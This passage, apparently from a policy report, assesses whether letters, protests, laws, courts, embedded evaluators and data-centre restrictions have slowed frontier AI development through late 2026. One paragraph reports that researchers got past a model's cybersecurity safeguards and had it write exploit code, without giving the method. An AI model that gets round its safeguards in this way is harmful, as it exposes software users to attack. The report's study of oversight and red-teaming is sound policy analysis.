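The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also proposed independent audits before training and official tracking of large pools of compute. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

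No lab announced the pause. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. He was describing the company's existing plans, so the letter should not be credited with this. His answer also revealed a weakness in the demand, because a lab between large training runs could have observed much of the pause without changing anything.

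Competition continued during the six months. Musk, who had signed the letter in March, announced a new lab, xAI, in July. A year after publication, the Future of Life Institute itself said that companies had responded with enormous investments in infrastructure for training larger models. The letter fails the first of the four tests, because no input to frontier training fell and no lab is known to have changed a training decision.

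If every lab had complied with the letter, AI progress would have slowed modestly. The best score on Epoch's index was then rising by about 8 points a year, so a complete six-month halt would have held it back by at most 4 points. The proposed pause was narrower, since labs could have continued research on models no stronger than GPT-4.

Some critics thought the letter's demand for a six-month pause was unenforceable. Bill Gates said that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem, which is the difficulty with unilateral restraint in the race models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone, thought six months was far too short. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, objected that the letter drew attention away from harm AI was already causing.

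The letter had more effect on politics than on training. Journalists credited it with making governments treat AI as more urgent, and Ian Hogarth, an investor who signed it, later chaired the British government's AI taskforce. In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. But governments also had other reasons to pay attention, because millions of people were using ChatGPT by then and GPT-4 was itself alarming.

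In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts signed it, including more than 100 AI professors. So did Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had not signed the March letter. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, replied that his government was looking at the issue "very carefully".

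The May 2023 statement did not ask anyone to stop work, which helps explain why the heads of the labs could sign it. In 1974, biologists made a specific request to halt, and the people doing the work supported it. AI campaigners made a specific request in March 2023 and had the labs' support in May, but they did not have both at the same time that year. The lab leaders' signatures may still have mattered later, because officials find it harder to dismiss a danger that the people creating it have acknowledged.

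### From a pause to a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further, with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported going ahead. The signatories included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

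This coalition was politically broader than most, and legislators took up its demand within a year. In September 2026, British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress. The statement's contribution is hard to judge because Amodei's essay and the publicity around Coxon's resignation came in the same month.

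Neither bill had become law by early October, and no government had enacted such a ban. Sobel's was a private member's bill, and these seldom pass without government support. Opponents also ask how a law would define the banned system. The Future of Life Institute suggested in 2023 that the compute used in a training run could serve as a rough measure of a model's power. Legislators could use a compute limit to stop a run before it began, whereas a ban that mentions only "superintelligence" would leave labs free to continue until somebody decided they were about to create it.

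### Protests at the labs

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and put his job as chief executive on hold to run it. The group wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems and an international agency similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Labs would have to guarantee that a system was safe before training it.

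PauseAI began with a handful of people outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In February 2024 its members gathered at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, partly because the company had relaxed its ban on military uses. On 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model, the movement held protests in thirteen countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul.

Stop AI, which activists formed in California in 2024, wants a permanent ban on AGI and uses civil disobedience. Police have arrested members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 the public defender's office subpoenaed Altman for the resulting trial, serving him on stage at a public event. That month or soon after, the group expelled a co-founder, whom one of its leaders accused of punching him in a dispute. The co-founder then disappeared, and Stop AI warned the police and OpenAI that he might be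 violent. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack followed.

The lockdown is the clearest response by a lab to either group, but it was a security measure rather than a change to training. Even a dramatic protest at an office may not interrupt a lab's work, because the chips are elsewhere and the researchers can work remotely for a few days.

The protest at Bodega Bay achieved more than these did, even though the opponents there had fewer than 2,000 members, so small numbers do not fully explain the difference. The opponents were fighting over a particular place, against a company that needed permission to build there, and they had six years to object. A lab can begin a training run without a public hearing, and outsiders may not learn of it until months later. Data centres are a closer equivalent to a reactor site, and some communities have put them to local ballots.

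Public opinion faces a similar obstacle, because telling a pollster that AI should slow down leaves the decision with politicians and companies. Italians could vote directly on nuclear power, and their votes closed the plants. Politicians have more reason to act on polls when voters care enough about AI to change their vote, which a simple for-or-against question does not measure. In the American study of utilities, too, protest was more effective when officials already sympathised with it. AI campaigners have such allies in Sobel, Sanders and Casar, but not in the Trump administration. Employees have another kind of leverage because labs need their work, and some wrote their own letter in July 2026.

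### Did the warnings speed AI up?

Some critics accuse the people who warned about powerful AI of helping to create it. For years these people argued that machines could become far more intelligent than humans and that whoever built them might gain enormous power. The critics say ambitious founders and investors heard these arguments and decided to build such machines first.

Good evidence supports part of this. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led an early funding round for Anthropic in 2021. The founders of both companies said they wanted to make AI safe, and both then became leading competitors in the race.

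But this evidence concerns warnings aimed at technologists and donors, not public campaigns for a slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all existed before the March 2023 letter, so it cannot have inspired them. Grace wrote in December 2022 that people around her who feared AI had usually dismissed slowing it down and tried to design a safe version instead. The backfire came mostly from that earlier effort to design safe AI.

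The fourth test also applies to this charge, since someone else might have built the same systems anyway. Google was spending heavily on AI before OpenAI existed, and cheaper computing would have attracted other companies. The warnings may still have added a competitor or brought the race forward. In Gan's scenario, a fourth lab shortens the takeoff by three months. If the warnings led to one extra lab, they could have sped up AI more than any campaign has yet slowed it.

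Criticism might also affect the wrong companies. Grace reports an objection from the writer Scott Alexander that campaigners would mostly discourage the labs that care about safety, leaving less careful ones to take the lead. But letters and protests have so far done little to slow the careful labs. The danger would be more serious if campaigners persuaded many safety-minded researchers to leave a single company while its rivals kept hiring.

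Campaigners who warn that AI will be immensely powerful may also unintentionally encourage governments to fund a military programme instead of pausing development. France is a partial precedent. Its government expanded nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis to depend less on foreign oil, and protesters could not stop it.

The reply is that officials' reaction depends on whether they think anyone could control the technology. Grace compares AI that would probably destroy the world to a machine that has no value to its owner. There is no economic pressure to build such a machine, however powerful it is, unless people misunderstand what it does. Campaigners who convince a government that superintelligence would let its owner dominate other countries give it a reason to race, but if they convince it that even the owner would lose control, it has a reason to stop and to want its rivals to stop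 too.

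## Can governments, courts and independent evaluators set the pace?

A government, unlike a protester, can order a lab to stop. How much an order slows AI development depends on which stage of the work it restricts. If officials stop a training run, they delay the next model. If they restrict a model's use inside the lab, the company can finish that model, but its staff cannot use it to build the successor. If they only block a release, work on better models can continue.

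### What the laws can stop

California came close to regulating training in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before spending more than $100 million to train a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down. The bill also prohibited using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and the state's attorney general could have asked a court to enforce this. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought the final version would probably do more good than harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

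A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the state cannot block a training run or a release.

Each lab also writes the framework it must follow. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complains that the framework Anthropic wrote for the state is weaker than its own safety policy and contains nothing binding on internal use. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces their exchange.

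California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits. The body could have withdrawn its certificate, but the developer could have carried on without one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers at DLA Piper think the California and New York laws, along with Illinois' SB 315, influenced a federal draft of June 2026. No state is known to have halted a model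 under any of these laws.

The European Union's AI Act is stronger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Under Article 93 it can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a lab could obey a recall in Europe while training a successor in the United States. The Commission does not appear to have used its recall power in the first four months.

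Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord has no legal force, so a company that broke its promise of internal controls and outside audits would face no penalty under it, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's anger.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

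The only forced withdrawal of a leading American model came from export controls, not from any of these laws. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on both. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter in which the government cited national security authorities and barred every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

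American export rules can treat a foreigner's access to controlled technology as an export even if that person is in California. An order about exports could therefore apply inside Anthropic's offices. The company could not reliably check each customer's nationality, so it switched off both models for every customer.

The immediate cause of the export controls was a report by Amazon researchers, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). The researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic replied that other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and produce similar code. The administration blamed Anthropic's response to the problem, and a senior official accused the company of "recklessness",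 according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments by the company. Anthropic left the underlying model unchanged and added a classifier, a separate AI filter that detects requests using the reported method and sends them to an older model. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic says the method now fails in more than 99% of tests. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to vetted American organisations that work on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

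As Anthropic described it, the directive restricted access to two finished models but did not cover any training run. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the company finished training three more between July and October. Its foreign researchers lost access to the two best models it had released, which may have slowed some experiments, but their American colleagues could still use them.

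The suspension therefore only partly passes the first of the four tests, because the lab lost permission to sell two models and to let some staff use them. Even if every lab had stopped all work for those 18 days, the best score on Epoch's index would have been only 0.7 to 0.8 points lower. The actual loss was probably far smaller.

The episode may matter more as a precedent. Commerce showed that it could remove a commercial model within hours, without a new law or a trial. A lab that fears the same treatment might test its next model longer. It might also move foreign researchers to other work, or keep its best model inside the company, where customers could not expose its flaws but American staff could still use it for research.

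### Vetting before release

In early June, before the Fable 5 order, President Trump signed an executive order that sought early access to new models for oversight, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, is responsible for the testing. Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, and labs choose whether to show it their models.

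Fable 5 had already gone through this kind of vetting. In the weeks before its launch, the American government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. No tester found a method that broke the safeguards broadly. Three days after the launch, officials acted on a narrower method that someone else had found. So a lab could cooperate with the vetting and still lose its model, because the vetting came with no licence that the government had to respect.

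OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a clearer example of a government delaying a release in advance. In late June, OpenAI gave the model only to a small set of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also describes a request to limit the model to vetted partners. The request applied to customers, so OpenAI's researchers could still use GPT-5.6 and train later models.

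Calling this a request may understate the pressure. OpenAI could see what had just happened to Anthropic, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no statute required his approval. Such improvised powers let officials act quickly, but labs can't know in advance what would satisfy the officials, who can also drop a demand as suddenly as they made it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement between the company and the administration as a fragile truce.

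### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI. The bill that came closest to giving the government power over the pace of development was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The bill would also let a new under secretary of commerce license independent bodies to assess the labs.

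This power would cover training, but the word "imminent" makes it a poor tool for setting the pace. An official might use it against a model that was about to help someone release a virus. It would be much harder to use against a lab whose models were improving faster than its safety research, because a catastrophe might not be imminent at any point in that process.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require labs to maintain ways of shutting their systems down, but this wouldn't slow development until someone used them. The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Of these bills, it would slow development the most, but it is the least likely to become law under the present administration.

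The midterm elections of November 2026 changed who will write the next bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll they cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

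Sponsors must reintroduce any unfinished bills when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will still need Republican votes for a strong bill. Most legislation needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax. The new majority can act alone in its committees, which can summon executives and demand documents. This might uncover incidents the labs would rather hide, but it would not stop them from training models.

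### Would a federal law weaken the states?

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, so a federal bill might give one official the power to halt AI development while removing states' power to impose stricter rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November changed this to a federal minimum standard that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November, and courts might have to decide whether a state or federal law was more protective.

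Supporters of a single national rule think that differing state laws raise costs and confuse companies. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework*, argues from the experience of other digital technologies that such a patchwork defeats its own purpose. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how much AI would add to the economy.

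Opponents of federal preemption worry that state rules will disappear before adequate federal ones replace them. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze on state laws proposed in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. One of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

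Fiefia had seen federal pressure defeat his own bill without preemption. The bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. Then a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The administration has also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considers onerous.

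The state laws now in dispute would slow AI very little, since those in California and New York mainly require developers to provide information. Federal preemption matters more for the laws states could pass next. California tried in 2024 to make safety a condition of training, and a later governor might sign a similar bill. A broad federal law could prevent that before anyone knew whether the federal government would use its own power to halt AI development.

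### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's second essay

Anthropic has been on both sides of this dispute. In June 2026 its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. In October its lobbyists promoted a draft bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz considered it a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, pointed out that it would also have stopped the federal government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

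On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a plan that differs sharply from it. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he argues that the labs must slow down and proposes five principles for legislation. The table draws on Common Dreams and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, which also describe what Anthropic has begun to do on its own.

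| Principle | What the law would require or let officials stop | Anthropic's related voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Reports before training, internal use and release | Already publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Officials could block models that testers find unsafe | Outside testing of some models |
| Embedded evaluators | Access for independent testers, with no power to stop work | Desks and system access for METR |
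| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor | A trial wait of 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Officials could block training or deployment above a capability threshold if safeguards fell short | A delay of at least six weeks in training its next model |

The last two principles go further than any American law in force, because they cover work inside the lab. Suppose a lab produces a new model every four months and can't begin the next one until the waiting period ends. A 60-day wait would stretch each cycle to six months and cut the pace by a third, and the 14-day wait would cut it by about a tenth.

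But researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited. If the new one made them 20% faster, 60 days without it would set them back only about 10 days, and 14 days would set them back little more than two. The speed limit would therefore slow research most if AI were doing nearly all of it, with each model much better at it than the last. Until then, the limit would act mainly as a checkpoint. This supports the criticism by Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, that the proposals would not prevent progress from accelerating dramatically.

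Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object for a different reason. They doubt that anyone can reliably tell from tests how dangerous a model may become, so a regulator that approves models one by one might merely legitimize dangerous work. This objection applies to any law based on testing, and is a reason to limit something officials can measure, such as compute or time.

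Amodei now sides with the states on preemption. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes passages in which Amodei says he wants federal law to be mainly a floor and would let people continue to sue labs that cause harm through carelessness, even if the labs had complied with the law. Bullock liked Amodei's essay but predicted that Anthropic would go on opposing strong bills. To test this, he proposed that someone write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it.

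### Courts and the Federal Trade Commission

A court can order a company to stop, but the person asking must usually show an actual or imminent injury, which is difficult for someone who fears what a future model might do. In June 2023, anonymous plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California, mainly over its use of personal data, and asked the court to temporarily freeze both commercial access to its products and their commercial development. They withdrew the suit that September without winning a freeze.

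Copyright owners have a firmer claim because they can point to works that a lab has already copied. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and asked the court to order them to destroy models that incorporated its articles. A lab under such an order could still train replacements on other data, so the delay would depend on how long training them took and whether the judge let the lab keep using the old models in the meantime.

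Companies can also use the courts against regulators. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has opened an inquiry into several labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, an official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could pursue a lab that misled the public about its safety measures. It has sometimes made companies delete their models. In 2021, for example, the photo-app maker Everalbum agreed to destroy facial-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures. But the inquiry doesn't stop labs from training models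 while the FTC collects evidence. The FTC has also proposed, in a separate policy statement, that federal law overrides some state AI rules, which suggests it is not eager to restrict the industry.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Independent evaluators need a lab's consent to see what it is building. METR has the deepest access so far. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company computers and roughly the same system access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work with its rivals, but it may share architectural details if it thinks a question justifies it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent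 chez Anthropic*.

METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto the findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. The rules are stricter inside METR, where colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects may not see the embedded team's material.

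Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

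OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment and has since announced it would admit embedded evaluators in at least some form. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, because each has trade secrets to protect. Before METR's terms became public, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

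The terms Anthropic announced do not let evaluators block training, internal use or release. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners report to an agency that can order the bank to change, while a lab's evaluators can only persuade or publish.

The UK AI Security Institute is closer to an examiner because it is part of a government, but it too relies on labs to provide their models and has no statutory power to stop a release. Labs have reason to cooperate because its specialists may find a flaw before criminals do, and because excluding them might worry customers and invite legislation.

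The Amazon researchers who found the weakness in Fable 5 had no power over its release, but their report reached officials who did, and the model was offline within three days of launch. Evaluators could influence releases this way more often if a law specified when officials must act on their findings, as Amodei's second principle would. The law would also have to specify who picks the evaluators, since Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own.

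## Can outsiders withhold chips, electricity, sites or money?

A lab can choose its own evaluators, but it depends on outsiders for chips, electricity, buildings and money. In 2026, American voters and governors made it harder for labs to get buildings.

### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers or expressed support. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

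The 27 approved measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that caps on size typically start at 25 megawatts, and that state law often protects projects that already have their approvals. A frontier training campus can draw hundreds of megawatts, so a 25-megawatt cap would keep one out unless the developer already has its permits.

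In Sunbury, Ohio, a city of fewer than 9,000 people, more than 78% of voters supported such a cap. The cap blocks a $2 billion site where Amazon had planned to start building in 2028, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Residents of Upper Sandusky, also in Ohio, had already pressured a company called Smartland into withdrawing its zoning request for a $900 million project. But local opposition sometimes fails. Fortune (2026) reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began a few weeks later.

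The opposition crosses party lines. *Election Aftershocks* (Nieboer, 2026), which counts a few more measures, puts median support for limits at roughly 77% both in counties that Donald Trump won and in those that Kamala Harris won. Most opponents worry about electricity bills, water and noise rather than the speed of AI research. This helps them recruit neighbours who have no opinion about superintelligence, but a developer can also satisfy many opponents without slowing down, for example by paying for its own grid connection. In July a House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their own grid connections (Jefferson Public Radio, *Inside the Box*, 2026).

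### Texas and the states

Local bans have so far delayed little data center capacity. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts, against 38 gigawatts expected to come online in 2027. State governments can affect much more capacity, and Texas has more planned than any other state.

Texas started restricting data centres under a Republican governor, Greg Abbott. Since August 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, has approved no new connections for large data centres while it completes an audit due by 10 December. The environmental regulator stopped issuing permits in September but resumed on 17 November, two weeks after Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa. She has pledged a new moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes protections for residents. Republicans still control the state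 Senate, so the two parties would have to agree on a law to end the moratorium.

Estimates of what the state pauses could affect vary enormously:

| What the estimate covers | Capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plans in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause | 158.6 GW, or 41% of all US plans | Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* |
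| Plans immediately exposed by Hinojosa's victory | about 13 GW | Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval* |
| Delay from a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 | about 3 GW | Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) |
| Existing delay from New York's pause on permits for large sites | nearly 1 GW | Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* |

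The first figure is so large because it includes everything developers have announced. Rystad Energy, a research firm, expects them to finish only 121 of the 300 gigawatts they have announced for 2027 to 2030. Only 16% of the planned capacity it expects them to finish still needs approval. If the pauses last a year longer than Hinojosa's moratorium is likely to last, Rystad expects American capacity to be about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177, or 4% less.

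Any effect would also come late. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, estimate that roughly three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 biggest states is already under construction. They consider the capacity due in 2028 much less secure, because developers have not started building most of that year's 62.2 gigawatts and Texas accounts for nearly 30%.

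Some investors expect worse, including Brad Gerstner, a venture capitalist who said on election night that 25% to 35% of the 2027 build-out could be at risk, according to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*. A loss that large would mean losing every 2027 project in those 20 states that has not broken ground, and perhaps some that have. The article also reports that by the next morning, senior leaders at OpenAI were discussing whether to lower their expectations for capacity in 2027. This is the most direct sign that a frontier lab considered the votes in its planning, but it comes from one anonymous source, and the article does not report that OpenAI made a decision.

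These estimates all combine frontier training with the other work data centres do. A lab with too few chips can protect its training runs by limiting customer use, so a 4% shortfall in the country's capacity would not necessarily reduce training by 4%.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium, and after the election he called for one "now". The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until the law mandates safety, according to ITPro's *The great data center backlash threatens to disrupt the future*. Developers could not escape the moratorium by moving to another state or end it by paying for a grid connection, but they could still build abroad. The bill would also face the same Senate filibuster and presidential veto as the other federal proposals.

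### Cancelled or moved?

Local opposition has ended some projects. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that the research company Relae counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments denied seven of the projects and used zoning bans to stop four more, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae values the 16 projects together at $64 billion.

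Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that another tracker, Heatmap Pro, counts about $130 billion of cancellations in the same three months and at least $260 billion since January. Both totals are uncertain because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) lists 75 projects worth about $130 billion for the first quarter, but it includes projects that opponents only delayed.

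A project's price covers several years of spending, so these totals can't be compared directly with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend in 2026. The totals also overstate how much opponents have stopped, because developers announce far more projects than they finish and would never have built many of the cancelled ones anyway.

A cancelled project may also reappear elsewhere, and the trackers don't subtract these replacements from their cancellation totals. The evidence on whether projects relocate is mostly prediction. Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research expects Texas projects that have power but no environmental permit to be delayed by 12 to 18 months. Those with neither will "probably go to Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere", he told clients in a note that Doan and colleagues quote. Nieboer, an analyst at the energy data company Enverus, expects developers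 to look for more sites because each one is less likely to succeed. Developers already hold land for an estimated 272 gigawatts. Opposition could therefore increase both the number of proposed data centres and the number of cancellations, even if companies finished just as many buildings as before.

Later delays also cost the developer more. Enverus estimates that a year's delay costs less than $1 million per megawatt before construction, but $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt once the chips have arrived and the site has no power. For a 100-megawatt site, the later delay would cost roughly $0.8 billion to $1.5 billion. Opponents would have the most leverage at that stage, but state law usually protects the project by then. They can stop a site more easily early on, when the developer has the least to lose by moving.

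### Shortages that nobody voted for

Ordinary problems have delayed data centres more than opponents have. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the data company Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the world's data-centre projects due that year could be late. Its reasons included power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition. Up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due in 2026 showed no signs of construction, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

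Rystad Energy's forecast implies about 72 gigawatts of additions in 2027 and 2028. The company expects slow construction to push nearly a third of this, more than 20 gigawatts, past its planned year. That is about seven times what it expects a new Texas pause to delay. The two delays can overlap, because a site waiting for a transformer loses no time from a permit pause that ends before the transformer arrives.

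Utilities have also made grid connections more expensive to reserve. Virginia will require 14-year commitments and up to $1.5 million per megawatt in collateral for contracts signed from January 2027, so a one-gigawatt campus could have to post $1.5 billion. Rystad Energy expects such rules to outlast the moratoriums, but mainly to discourage speculators who have no tenant. A well-funded lab could afford the collateral, and might even get power sooner if speculators left the queue.

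Memory chips have also been scarce. SK Hynix, a leading supplier of the fast memory that AI chips need, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. A shortage like this raises everybody's costs, but AI companies can usually outbid phone and laptop makers, so it probably affects frontier training less than you might expect from the rise in memory prices.

### Buterin's argument for building less

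Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, defended the opposition to data centres on 8 November without claiming that AI might kill everyone (Frances, 2026). He wrote that better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years, "probably sooner", what larger ones could do in two. He argued that the world could use the extra time to protect itself against cyberattacks and biological threats, and that delaying AI by a year would delay science by much less, because research also depends on many other things.

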